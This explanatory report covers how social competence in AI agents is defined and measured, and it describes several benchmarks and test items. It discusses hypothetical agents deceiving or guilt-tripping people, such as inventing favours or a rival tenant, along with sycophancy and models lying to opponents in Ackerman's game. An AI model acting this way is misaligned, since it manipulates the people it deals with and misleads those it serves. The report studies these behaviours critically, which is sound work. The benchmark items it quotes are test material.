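# Social competence in AI agents: how it is measured, the harms of weak and strong skill, and what this means for deployment

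## What does social competence mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Such agents answer customers, keep people company, bargain over prices and send messages in their users' names. Social competence is the ability to reach goals when dealing with others, in ways that suit the situation and respect the people in it. Researchers in human communication and child development used the idea for decades before anyone applied it to software.

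Suppose a manager asks an agent to move Thursday's budget review with a colleague whose father has just died. The agent could send her a warm note telling her to take all the time she needs. She would be grateful, but the review would not get a new date and the budget would miss its deadline. Or the agent could write that the whole team is waiting for her and has already covered for her twice. She would feel guilty and agree to Monday, the day before the funeral. A better message would offer brief condolences, propose two dates later in the month and add that a deputy can stand in if neither suits.

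### Effectiveness and appropriateness

The warm note and the guilt-laden one fail in different ways, and a single scale from bad to good would hide that difference. *(Re)Introducing communication competence to the health professions* (Spitzberg, 2013) describes a model with two scales, which Spitzberg developed with Cupach and other colleagues. Effectiveness is the degree to which someone achieves outcomes that are preferable in the circumstances. Appropriateness is the degree to which others see the conduct as legitimate and fitting. Spitzberg calls conduct that is appropriate but ineffective "sufficing" (the warm note) and conduct that is effective but inappropriate "maximizing" (the guilt-laden note). A curt reminder that the colleague ignores would be "minimizing", since it fails on both scales, and the message with two later dates would be "optimizing", since it succeeds on both.

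Appropriateness involves more than following rules. A doctor who cries with a patient after giving bad news breaks a professional rule, but the patient may still find it right. For Spitzberg, effectiveness is also more than getting what one set out to get. When a situation has no good outcome, the effective course is the one that does the least damage. The budget review may be such a case: if every date before the deadline falls in the week of the funeral, an agent that tells the manager this and suggests asking for an extension has done well, even though it hasn't moved the review. The two criteria also affect each other over time. People withdraw from those who treat them badly, so the colleague who gave way on Monday may be slower to answer the next request.

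Using a social skill more does not always make someone more competent. Spitzberg points out that too much eye contact becomes staring and too many questions feel like an interrogation. Four paragraphs of condolence from the manager's scheduling software would probably also feel excessive.

Spitzberg's most radical claim is that competence is an impression an observer forms of someone's conduct in a given context, rather than an ability. Skills only make a favourable impression more likely. His best evidence comes from assertiveness training. In the 1970s and 1980s psychologists taught people to assert themselves, and outside raters, mostly professionals and counselling students, judged the resulting behaviour competent. Researchers eventually asked the people on the receiving end, who found it effective but not very likeable or appropriate. Spitzberg conjectures that communicators are the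 best judges of their own effectiveness and that the other people present are the best judges of appropriateness. He reports correlations of only 0.25 to 0.50 between how people rate their own communication and how others rate it, so self-assessment is a poor guide to appropriateness.

Developmental psychologists reached a similar view. *The Nature of Social Competence* (1997), a theoretical review by Rose-Krasnor, defines competence as effectiveness in social interaction, but counts the other party's perspective as well as one's own, which covers much of what Spitzberg calls appropriateness. In *Integrating theoretical, measurement, and intervention models of youth social competence*, Dirks, Treat and Weersing (2007) describe how researchers first looked for competence in the child's character, then in types of behaviour, and had problems with both approaches. One study they cite found that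 popular children started more social contact than their less popular peers on the playground but less in the classroom, so the same act was apparently not equally apt in both places. Judges also disagree, since classmates may accept aggression that adults condemn. Dirks and colleagues therefore favour McFall's 1982 definition of competence as "somebody's judgment that a person's behavior in a given situation was effective".

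Calling a model socially competent is therefore incomplete without specifying the situation and the judge. But for AI agents, the judge's impression cannot be the whole standard. Suppose that nobody had in fact covered for the grieving colleague, and that she never finds out. She may rate the message as entirely proper because it deceived her, so an agent that is good at deceiving would score well on appropriateness. A textbook treatment, Macmillan's *What Is Interpersonal Communication Competence?*, addresses this problem with a third criterion, that communication should be ethical and treat people fairly. It is simpler to include fairness in appropriateness, which then means how far an agent's conduct respects the norms of the situation and the legitimate interests of the people it affects, whether or not they notice. Effectiveness remains how far the agent reaches its goal in the interaction.

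This repair requires somebody to decide which interests are legitimate. Spitzberg (2000) warned in *What is good communication?* that any criterion of good and bad communication has ideological implications. Few people would defend the invented favours, but many more would disagree about how hard an agent may push in a salary negotiation.

### Social intelligence, empathy and other neighbours

People often use several related terms in place of "social competence", but an agent can have the quality each one describes without being socially competent. The oldest term is social intelligence, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike defined in 1920 as the ability to deal with people. He distinguished it from abstract intelligence, which concerns ideas, and mechanical intelligence, which concerns objects. Social intelligence is a general capacity that underlies behavior and is hard to measure directly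 even in humans, whereas competence shows in how an agent behaves in a particular kind of situation. Mathur, Liu and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in informal course notes in *Artificial Social Agents*, and ask whether an agent could seem competent in many contexts without being socially intelligent. It plausibly could, at least in a narrow role. For example, a booking agent with well-chosen templates for illness, bereavement and parental leave might handle all three decently while understanding very little.

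Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. It helps with almost every social task, including bad ones. To make the colleague feel guilty, for example, an agent needs a fair idea of what she believes she owes her team. The warm note that produced no date showed plenty of empathy, in the sense of recognising and responding to another's feelings. Likeability is an even weaker sign of competence. Some studies of children have used popularity with classmates as a measure of it, but an agent that agrees to everything may be well liked by others while failing the person it works for.

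Chatbot developers tend to think of social competence in terms of skills. *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health*, a systematic review, lists empathetic responses, attentiveness, politeness, humour and small talk among the features that such systems now have. If Spitzberg is right, these skills only predict competence, and whether a joke helps a frightened patient depends on the particular conversation.

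In *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents*, Mathur, Liang and Morency (2024) give the fullest list of the social abilities an agent would need. They take five from an earlier model of human social intelligence and add interaction as a sixth.

| Ability | What it consists of | In the case of the budget review |
|---|---|---|
| Social perception | Picking up socially relevant information | Noticing that her replies have become short |
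| Social knowledge | Knowing facts and norms | Knowing that people rarely work in the days around a parent's funeral |
| Social memory | Storing and recalling knowledge about oneself and others | Recalling that she has already postponed once, and why |
| Social reasoning | Drawing inferences from social cues and common sense | Inferring that "I'll manage" may not mean yes |
| Social creativity | Reasoning about how a social situation could be or could have been different | Considering how she would take a message that mentioned the deadline |
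| Social interaction | Engaging with others so that each side adjusts to the other | Dropping the subject of dates when she writes about her father |

Mathur and colleagues note that some researchers call social creativity "theory of mind". The two overlap only partly, because inferring what "I'll manage" means also involves working out what someone thinks, and the table puts that under reasoning. A more important limit of the inventory is that all six abilities are as useful to a manipulator as to a considerate assistant. An agent can have all of them, including knowledge of social norms, and still break those norms or treat people badly.

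### Does software act socially at all?

Someone might object that none of this vocabulary fits a computer program. The standard view in philosophy, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, is that to act is to do something intentionally, and that an entity without intentions merely behaves. Kenneth Himma argues that agency also requires consciousness, because only a being that can have beliefs, desires and intentions can be the source of an action. Philip Brey likewise ties action to rational thought and self-interested judgement. Carissa Véliz, who holds that algorithms cannot be moral agents, adds that independence from human help proves little, since tornadoes also have it. If these philosophers are right, an agent that sends a guilt-laden message has not performed a social act, and calling it socially competent or incompetent seems to be a category mistake.

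Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, argue that agency comes in kinds and degrees. They reject the assumption behind these positions that a single threshold separates agents from everything else. A threshold high enough to exclude software, they argue, also casts doubt on whether infants, bonobos and dolphins are agents, and perhaps adults some of the time. A self-driving car, which reacts faster than any driver, may have a great deal of agency in space and time but almost none in the social domain. For example, pedestrians in Lisbon may expect cars to mount the pavement to let an ambulance through a narrow street, while pedestrians in San Francisco might be alarmed by it, and the car cannot readily adapt to the difference. Someone apportioning blame after an accident needs to know which decisions the car made and which the driver made, and declaring that the car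 is not an agent makes that harder to find out.

Symons and Abumusab also consider a less demanding standard, the three conditions of minimal agency that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009. The system must be distinguishable from its surroundings, be a source of activity in them, and regulate that activity by some norm. A gliding bird meets these conditions because it adjusts its flight, but a drifting cloud does not. Symons and Abumusab argue that chatbots meet them at the level of conversation, because a chatbot is a distinguishable party to the exchange, shapes it through its own internal constraints, and adapts its replies to rules and expectations. Their example of such constraints is the 23 rules built into Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot.

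This last step is the weakest in the argument. Rules written by engineers are not obviously the chatbot's own norms, and an opponent could say that a spam filter also regulates its activity by rules. The argument about method is stronger, and it does not depend on the three conditions. One can establish that a message produced a date, that it did so by inventing a debt, and that the recipient had an interest in not being deceived, without knowing whether the software intended or felt anything. Himma could accept all of these findings and still decline to call the software an agent.

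The dispute does matter for blame. Symons and Abumusab separate agency from moral agency and take no position on whether software could ever be a moral agent. As long as it is not one, responsibility for the guilt-laden message must lie with people, whether the manager, the firm that deployed the agent or the developers who trained it. The dispute also matters for whether we can apply words that seem to presuppose an intention, as "manipulation" does on some theories. Users' impressions will not settle the dispute. Symons and Abumusab observe that people readily ascribe full human agency to chatbots, and that developers encourage this by having the software speak in the first person or pretend to have a body.

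### Who may gain and who may lose

An agent's conduct can affect people in at least four positions. The user operates the agent or talks to it. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. In the budget case the manager is both, but on an airline's helpline the traveller is the user and the airline is the principal, which the traveller may easily forget if the agent is friendly. The counterparty is the person or agent it deals with on the principal's behalf, here the grieving colleague. A bystander is someone who is affected but neither uses the agent nor negotiates with it, such as a deputy who loses a free Monday.

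A socially competent agent is effective for somebody, usually its principal, and can therefore be a problem for others. Suppose an agent negotiating rents for a landlord correctly infers from a tenant's messages that she has a newborn and dreads moving, and it holds out for the full increase. The landlord will be pleased, but it is less clear whether the tenant has been wronged. A counterparty has no legitimate interest in winning every negotiation, and landlords have always profited from tenants' reluctance to move. If the agent invents a rival applicant to frighten her, it clearly violates a legitimate interest of hers. Deliberately playing on her dread of moving falls somewhere between hard bargaining and deception, and people will disagree about whether it is acceptable. If only the landlord rated the agent, it would appear equally successful in all three cases.

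Some losses do not show up in anyone's rating of an AI agent. Symons and Abumusab discuss Duet, a Google system announced in 2023 that could attend video meetings in a user's place and deliver the user's talking points. Each person who sends a proxy saves an hour, but if everybody does, colleagues no longer meet, and they lose whatever the meeting did for trust among them. Symons and Abumusab argue that such harms to institutions, norms and relationships do not always reduce to harms to individuals.

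### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

An agent's capability is what it can do when it tries or is told to. Its propensity is what it tends to do in ordinary use. Evidence about one is poor evidence about the other. A language model may write a highly effective appeal to guilt on request but never produce one when a manager simply asks for a new date, while another model may be less skilled at such appeals but make them often. This also applies to good conduct. An agent that can recognise grief in a test may still send its standard reminder to a bereaved person.

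Human psychology has a close parallel. Gumpel, in *Are social competence difficulties caused by performance or acquisition deficits?*, discusses the difference between people who never learned a social skill and people who have the skill but do not use it. Spitzberg's model also separates knowledge and skill from motivation, the willingness to use them. The parallel is imperfect because an agent's propensities shift with its instructions, while a person's character mostly does not. One line from the principal, such as "get a date this week whatever it takes", can change how the same model treats the same colleague. A claim about propensity therefore has to state the instructions and setting it applies to.

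Three terms for influence depend on these distinctions. Persuasion changes what someone believes or does by giving reasons they can inspect and reject, as when the agent truthfully tells the colleague that the budget is due on the 14th. Manipulation instead works by deceiving people, pressuring them or exploiting a weakness, though theorists disagree about exactly where it begins. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests, as when the agent assures the manager that nobody could object to a meeting on the day before a funeral.

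## What can written tests of social understanding show?

An agent's propensities show only in use, but researchers can examine some of the abilities behind them with written tests. They give a language model a short story, ask a question about the people in it and compare the answer with a key. Such tests are cheap, anyone can repeat them, and psychologists have already given many of them to people, so researchers can compare a model's score with human scores. The difficulty is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. A model that answers correctly about a grieving colleague may have worked out what she feels, but the question may also have been in its training data, or the model may just be skilled with language in general.

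### Four kinds of question

The false-belief task comes from research on young children. In the version Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983, a character sees an object go into one container and leaves the room, someone moves the object, and the child has to say where the character will look for it. A child who names the new place has confused what the character believes with what is true. In another version, a character finds a bag full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate". Children learn to answer correctly at around four to six. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Michal Kosinski had an assistant write forty new tasks of this kind for language models, and that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, solved about as many as six-year-olds do. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) introduces a harder version, on which the best recent models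 match a small group of adults.

A faux pas test concerns remarks that unintentionally embarrass or hurt someone. In one story, Helen's husband invites her friend Sarah to a surprise party for Helen. The day before, Sarah spills coffee on a dress in front of Helen and says she was going to wear it to Helen's party. The test-taker has to say whether anyone said something awkward, who it was, why it was awkward, and whether Sarah had remembered that the party was a surprise. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 comparison by Strachan and colleagues in which GPT-4 scored about 60 per cent on the children's version and people about 90. GPT-4 tended to recognise that a remark could offend but gave no definite answer on whether the speaker knew. In the paper's own data, from November 2023, GPT-4 came close to human accuracy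 on the adult version, though up to 42 per cent of its answers contained a "maybe" or similar hedge. It is debatable whether a hedge should count as a failure, since the story never states what Sarah remembered. The expected answer to the question about the speaker's knowledge is also "no" in every faux pas story, so a test-taker that always said no would get full marks on that question.

Tests of emotional understanding describe a situation and ask what the person in it most likely feels. In one item from the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU), an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace. The options are joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness, and relief is the obvious choice.

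In situational judgement tests, which employers use to select staff, the test-taker judges what someone should do in a described situation. For example, Surbhi starts a new job where nobody is particularly friendly. He can have fun with his friends outside work, concentrate on doing the job well, make an effort to talk to people, or leave. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five tests, two on understanding emotions and three on choosing a good response. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people. Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, used a teamwork test in which the test-taker picks the best and worst of four actions in each of twelve situations. Total scores can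 range from -24 to +24. The best chatbot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 19.4, and 276 people averaged 14.2.

How AI models compare with people on these tests depends heavily on which people took them. Schlegel and colleagues took their human averages from the studies that first validated the tests, mostly on university students and paid online workers, who may have had little reason to concentrate. The people who took the teamwork test were applicants competing for places in pilot training, and ChatGPT and Gemini did no better than they did.

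### NICE, step by step

Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, compared newer models with people on a test built with unusual care. They wanted the scores to show which ability a model lacks, so they first had to define those abilities. They started from eight classical theories of human social intelligence, recent reviews on AI and interviews with ten experts. Sixteen experts then rated each proposed component for necessity, relevance and distinctness, and a group of five discussed the disputed ones and voted on them. Nine experts compared the remaining components in pairs to give each one a weight. Altogether, 23 people took part, some in more than one stage.

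The resulting framework has four categories. Cognition covers taking in social information, interaction covers acting on it, experience covers learning from what happens next, and norm covers the rules and moral limits that apply throughout. Qi and colleagues divided these categories into 11 dimensions and 34 narrower facets. Communication, for example, includes conversation over many turns, non-verbal behaviour, and synchrony, which means matching the other person's mood and rhythm.

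Two researchers then prepared 137 items set in everyday Chinese life, adapting 88 from existing tests and writing 49 new ones, and matched each item to a single facet. Twelve evaluators who had not written any of the items rated each one for clarity, relevance to its dimension and neutrality, and the team revised any that scored below 3.5 out of 5. Each item presents a situation and three responses: one good, one partly reasonable, and one that ignores something important or is inappropriate. The test-taker ranks them from best to worst and gets credit only if the whole order matches the key, so a random guess is right one time in six. Unlike an ordinary multiple-choice question, the ranking also shows whether the test-taker recognises the bad response.

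In April 2026, Qi and colleagues gave the items to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus, three times each. The models averaged 0.751, compared with 0.704 for 14 Chinese adults.

| Category | Dimension | Five models | 14 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Social perception | 0.789 | 0.667 |
| Cognition | Understanding and insight | 0.806 | 0.815 |
| Interaction | Communication | 0.428 | 0.518 |
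| Interaction | Using emotional information | 0.956 | 0.827 |
| Interaction | Relationship management | 0.851 | 0.846 |
| Interaction | Self-consistency | 0.722 | 0.583 |
| Experience | Learning by observation | 0.639 | 0.607 |
| Experience | Learning from feedback | 0.789 | 0.685 |
| Norm | Sociocultural knowledge | 0.672 | 0.714 |
| Norm | Social responsibility | 0.900 | 0.726 |
| Norm | Morals and ethics | 0.717 | 0.732 |

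All five models scored lowest on communication, the only dimension on which people clearly did better. One item about a first meeting lists a 180-degree bow as a possible greeting. Ten of the 14 people ranked it worst, but Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ranked it second on every run. GPT-5.5 explained the bow as a sign of politeness, whereas one participant said that nobody would really do it. An agent that makes this mistake might choose a good greeting itself but fail to warn a user against a ridiculous one.

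The communication result is fragile, however. The dimension has only 12 items, of which the models got about five right and the people about six. Qi and colleagues trace most of the gap to items about conversation over many turns, but Claude Opus 4.7 got all of those items right and Qwen3.6-Plus got none right, so the gap doesn't seem to be a general weakness of language models. People also found communication the hardest dimension, and the evaluators had given its items their lowest marks for clear wording and a stable ranking, so some of the errors may come from the items themselves.

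Overall, the models lead people by between six and seven questions out of 137. Qi and colleagues report this lead as statistically significant, but they count 15 models, apparently five models run three times each, and repeated runs of one model are not independent. When they allow for the choice of questions, the range for people overlaps with the range for each model. Fourteen educated native speakers of Chinese are enough to show that the questions are answerable and roughly how hard they are. The data support the conclusion that leading models agree with a panel of Chinese experts about as well as educated Chinese adults do. They do not show that models are more socially intelligent than people, or how the models would do on questions set in other countries. The weighting also affects how well the total measures social competence, because the experts gave the whole norm category 11 per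 cent, although appropriateness depends heavily on norms.

### Social skill or skill with words?

Psychologists had trouble with written tests of social understanding long before language models existed. Edward Thorndike's definition of social intelligence had two sides, understanding people and acting wisely towards them. Liu, Rabbani and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Gaze of LLMs*, note that some later definitions kept only the first, such as Wedeck's "capacity to judge correctly the feelings, moods, and motivations of individuals". Understanding is also better suited to written tests than action is. The best-known early instrument, the George Washington Social Intelligence Test of the 1920s, consisted largely of multiple-choice questions about social situations, remarks and human behaviour.

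In 1937 Robert Thorndike, Edward's son, and Saul Stein reviewed these attempts and concluded that the test depended so heavily on the ability to work with words and ideas that it largely masked any differences in social intelligence. Lee Cronbach wrote in his 1960 textbook on psychological testing that social intelligence remained undefined and unmeasured after fifty years of intermittent study, and Frank Landy called his 2006 review *The Long, Frustrating, and Fruitless Search for Social Intelligence*. Martin Ford and Marie Tisak had more success in 1983, when they replaced written questions with ratings by teachers and classmates and a live interview. Their social measures correlated with one another and were distinct from academic measures, which suggests that the earlier failures were at least partly due to the written format.

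The suspicion is stronger with language models, because they learn from text. *The performance of ChatGPT and Bing on a computerized adaptive test* (Klein and Kovacs, 2024) found that two early chatbots outscored about 95 per cent of people on a vocabulary test. The STEU requires test-takers to distinguish precisely between words like "relief" and "hope", and Holl-Etten and colleagues note that faux pas questions require complex verbal ability as well as social reasoning. The models may therefore outscore people partly because they have better vocabulary and reading skills.

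Comparing many models' scores on social and academic tests can show whether the social tests measure more than general capability. *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 models this way and found only a weak correlation. Its social questions came from requests for advice on Reddit, and its answer key came from the five most endorsed replies. GPT-3.5 did slightly better than GPT-4 on the social questions (55.2 against 54.4 per cent), although GPT-4 was 14 points ahead on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Many of the errors were what Xu and colleagues call superficially friendly. For instance, when someone had suffered harm, the models recommended tolerance however serious the harm was.

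Xu and colleagues conclude that social intelligence is distinct from academic intelligence in language models. Noise could also explain the weak correlation, because a noisy test correlates weakly with everything, and Reddit votes are a noisy guide to good advice. The 13 models also came from only four families, and all are now old. In NICE, the two best models overall were the two worst at communication, which hints at the same distinction, but fewer than two questions separate the best model from the worst on communication.

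Other evidence suggests the opposite. Ackerman's belief scores are higher for newer and generally more capable models. In *SOCIALEVAL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), larger open models did better than smaller ones on questions about interpersonal skill. On balance, scores for recognising beliefs and suitable responses seem to rise largely with general capability, and nobody has yet shown with a large and varied set of models how much of the variation in scores general capability leaves unexplained. Until someone does, a high score on a written social test adds little to what a buyer could guess from the model's general capability.

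### Remembered items and altered ones

Another objection is contamination, which means that the test may have been in a model's training data. This is a serious worry for the older tests, because the full item lists of several that Schlegel and colleagues used are online. Researchers have tried to rule it out in different ways. Kosinski commissioned new stories, and Mittelstädt and colleagues chose a test whose answer key had never been published. Schlegel and colleagues had GPT-4 write new tests, which 467 people found about as hard as the originals. GPT-4 could hardly have done this by recalling old answers. These replies deal fairly well with memorised answers, but a model could still have learned the pattern of such stories and predict a false belief whenever a container passes from one person to another.

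Tomer Ullman tested that possibility in 2023 by altering a detail. If the bag labelled "chocolate" is transparent, the character can see the popcorn and has no false belief. GPT-3.5 passed the original item but failed many altered ones by giving the answer that was correct for the original. At the time this was good evidence that the model matched patterns instead of following what the character could know.

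Ackerman's experiment shows how much newer models have improved. The model plays a text game with a teammate and opponents, who come and go while objects are moved between a bag, a box and a basket. At the end, one of the characters has to name the contents of a container to score a point. The model can give another character information or ask for it, losing half a point either way, or pass and lose nothing. If the teammate saw a ball go into the box and left before someone replaced it with a banana, the model should tell her about the banana. If someone put the ball back before the end, the teammate is right again by luck and the model should pass. A model that always tells gets only half marks, and the classic answer "she is mistaken" is no longer enough by itself.

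Ackerman gave 26 such scenarios to 28 models. When the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The newest models matched humans at tracking what others knew, but none could reliably tell when it lacked information itself. When they could write out their reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on everything. Among the models that succeeded without written reasoning, extra changes of belief lowered accuracy but extra irrelevant events did not, as expected if they were tracking beliefs. The human group was ten people from AI-related chat channels, and Ackerman uses it only to show that the scenarios are clear and solvable.

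So Ullman's finding was right for the models of its time but no longer describes the best ones. Ackerman's results suggest that an operator who switches off the reasoning trace to make an agent faster or cheaper may remove some of the ability that the test measured. Reasoning in writing also made models more likely to lie to their opponents. The scoring allowed this, so a high score in this game is not evidence of good conduct.

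Perfect accuracy may even be a misleading sign that a model understands people. Birch and Bloom showed in 2007 that adults who know where an object is overestimate the chance that a character who is mistaken about its location will look there. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes the argument that a model without such biases may be a poor guide to how people reason. To anticipate what a colleague will assume, an agent needs to allow for her mistakes.

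### Whose answer counts as right?

The right answer to a false-belief question follows from the facts of the story, but for questions about emotions or good manners, someone has to decide which answer counts as correct. One STEU item describes an event that may have bad consequences and that nobody can do much about. The keyed answer is "scared", but in *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents* a model answered "distressed", which seems just as sensible, under two of three set-ups. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) cites work in which people rated some of a model's "wrong" STEU answers as plausible. It also objects that the STEU reflects Western conventions about showing emotion.

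Mittelstädt and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their teamwork test. Its answer key comes from 109 experts, and a high score means agreement with Western professional judgement. In one of the twelve situations, none of the five chatbots ever chose the action the experts thought best, though 59 per cent of the pilot applicants did. We cannot tell from the score whether the chatbots misread the situation or applied a different but defensible view of teamwork.

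Translating a test can expose problems with its items or answer key. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 480 items in both Chinese and English. On recognising hidden emotions, GPT-5 scored 57.6 per cent in Chinese and 31.9 in English, and no model exceeded 38.3 in English. The gap probably comes from the test, because a model developed mainly in English is unlikely to understand feelings so much better in Chinese. Some items may lose their cues in translation, or their answer key may fit Chinese habits of restraint. In one item, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as immature, and the junior asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" The answer key gives aversion or dissatisfaction, but most models chose grievance, as readers elsewhere might well do too.

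A test whose answer key represents a known group can still show whether an agent shares that group's expectations, which is worth knowing before the agent writes to its members. The result is a poor basis for general claims about what is appropriate, and averaging answer keys from different cultures would only hide where those cultures disagree.

### From recognising to acting

Chen and colleagues used 153 branching stories to compare how well models recognise social skills with how well they use them. The model chooses what the main character says at each turning point. The best models were only 3 to 5 points below the human average on separate questions about which line shows a given interpersonal skill, but 17 to 24 points below it at choosing lines that led to the character's goal. Models tended to prefer kind and cooperative lines even when these ended in failure, a pattern similar to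 the warm note in the budget example. The size of the gap is uncertain because the human group was 20 graduate students with 14 stories each, and the models date from early 2025 or before.

Sometimes a model has a social ability but does not use it unless prompted. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models played an employee who decides each round whether to work or shirk while a computer-run employer decides whether to inspect. Doing well requires considering how one's own choices shape what the employer expects. GPT-4.1 earned far less than the 67 people who played, but it matched them when the prompt told it to predict the employer's next choice before making its own. Gumpel describes the same pattern of unused ability in people. GPT-5 did not need the added instruction, and it outperformed people at a version of rock-paper-scissors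 against opponents of varying sophistication. However, better results do not always come from better understanding. Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more with the added instruction, although its predictions about the employer were worse than chance.

The gap is even wider in conversation. GPT-5 was near the top of the nine models that Lv and colleagues tested at recognising emotions and judging situations, but when its dialogue was rated, it came last in Chinese and eighth in English. One user said her husband had come late and without a gift to their anniversary dinner, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao, a Chinese model with a lower recognition score, named the hurt of coming second to a colleague. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then gave her communication frameworks and a list of options.

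## How is social competence measured in live interaction?

Researchers who test live interaction study whole exchanges because an agent may recover from a poor reply. The woman who got a list of options from GPT-5 after her anniversary dinner, for example, can say that the list doesn't help, and the next reply will show whether the agent can recover. Some researchers have models play characters who want something from each other, some have them play games, and some ask people who have interacted with an agent what they thought of it. To save money, researchers often use a second language model as the partner and a third as the judge, so it matters whether people would react and judge the same way.

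### Role-play with private goals

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2023) introduced the role-play environment on which several later tests are based. It has 40 characters, each with an occupation, personality traits, values, a way of making decisions and a secret. A scenario puts two of them in a situation that both know about, such as the sale of an antique chair priced at $100. Each also has a private goal. In this example, the buyer wants to pay $80 and the seller wants to get $90. How much the characters know about each other depends on their relationship. Friends, relatives and romantic partners know everything except each other's secrets, acquaintances know a few facts, and strangers know nothing.

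The two players take turns, and on each turn a player can speak, gesture, do something physical, stay silent or leave, all in text. The episode ends when someone leaves or after 20 turns, which is normally enough for people to finish. Each of the 90 scenarios has five pairs of characters, which makes 450 tasks. The budget review would fit this format well. The manager's agent would try to find a new date before the deadline, and a second model would play the colleague, whose private goal is to keep the week of the funeral free.

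Afterwards a judge, either a person or GPT-4, scores each player on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What the judge considers | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | How far the player reached its private goal | 0 to 10 |
| Believability | Whether it behaved naturally and in character | 0 to 10 |
| Knowledge | Whether it learned something new and important | 0 to 10 |
| Secret | Whether it kept what it wanted to hide | -10 to 0 |
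| Relationship | Whether the relationship and its own reputation gained or suffered | -5 to 5 |
| Social rules | Whether it broke social norms or laws | -10 to 0 |
| Financial and material benefits | What it gained or lost, now and in the long run | -5 to 5 |

Goal completion corresponds closely to effectiveness. Social rules and relationship each cover part of appropriateness, but together they may still miss some of it. For example, a lie that nobody discovers leaves the relationship intact.

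GPT-4 was the best of the four models in the original experiments, averaging 7.62 for goal completion. On the 20 hardest tasks, Zhou and colleagues also had people play against it without telling them who their partner was. The people scored 5.95 for goal completion and GPT-4 scored 4.85. GPT-4 bargained badly. As a buyer with a target price of $454, it sometimes opened by offering exactly that, so any concession took it over the target, whereas people opened at around $400. It also offered compromises quickly, while people held out for what they wanted. The people did slightly worse on social rules (-0.6 against 0), so they may have succeeded partly by pushing harder, though with only 40 conversations this difference could easily be chance.

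### What newer role-plays add

SOTOPIA's characters usually express themselves clearly, and real people often don't. *Social Veil* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made one of the two players hard to understand. That player spoke vaguely, let strong emotion crowd out the facts, or followed different cultural conventions, such as saying "We'll think about it" to mean no. Measuring only goals would have understated the effect on the four small models paired with such partners. Their scores for goals and knowledge fell by 20 to 30 per cent, but their relationship score fell by 45 per cent and a new score for mutual understanding fell by 52 per cent.

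Telling the models to ask clarifying questions hardly helped. With a vague partner, Qwen2.5-7B's score for mutual understanding stayed at 1.9 out of 5, versus 4.5 with a clear one. The test design may partly explain this, because the difficult partner's instructions included ways of blocking understanding, such as withholding confirmation, whereas a vague colleague will usually explain what she meant when asked.

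People also respond to faces and posture. *Can Agents Read the Room?* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do, using 240 scenes from the first season of the television series *Friends*, turned into stylised pictures. Each character was given a manner of speaking, a way of handling conflict and a social goal. In one scene, Chandler says he is fine but looks miserable, and Monica should respond to how he looks. Seven models averaged 94 out of 100 at staying in role. They averaged 50 at adapting to the other characters when they first described the pictures in words, and 31 when they worked directly from the pictures.

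Failure to recognise expressions doesn't fully explain the drop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the pictures almost perfectly (2.94 out of 3 in a manual check), but its score for adapting to the expressions fell from 72 to 34 when it did not have to describe them. If this carries over to video calls, an agent may respond better to a customer's expression when its operator has it first write down what it sees.

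*From Vision to Interaction* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model reads people separately from how well it influences them. The tested model plays a sales assistant in ALIVE-World, a simulated clothes shop. It sees the shop from a first-person view and can walk, gesture and talk while one to three customers come and go. Other models play the customers and record each customer's mood, attitude to the assistant and interest in each product, which the researchers can compare with the assistant's guesses.

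Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate, identifying customers' emotions 64 per cent of the time and their intentions 81 per cent of the time, and it sold something to 44 per cent of them. Claude Opus 4.6 identified emotions only 41 per cent of the time but sold to 62.5 per cent. Each model had just 32 episodes in the shop, so this gap in sales could be chance. Still, there is no sign among the other ten models that those better at reading emotions tended to sell more. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking read emotions almost as well as Gemini but sold to only 22 per cent. The shop also exposed a weakness that a conversation between two players cannot reveal. With three customers present, some models waited outside the fitting room for one customer while the other two gave up and left.

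*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has trained annotators compare two anonymous models, each of which writes a character's thoughts and next line. At least three annotators judge each pair, picking the better reply or marking both as good or both as poor. In one scenario, Alex, whose start-up has just raised money, meets a former colleague whose department faces restructuring, and Alex isn't sure whether to talk about work. Annotators cast 17,676 votes on 15 models. The rankings were fairly stable within one kind of scene, such as family or romance, but poorly predicted the rankings in other kinds. A firm choosing a model for one role should therefore look at results for similar situations rather than the overall ranking.

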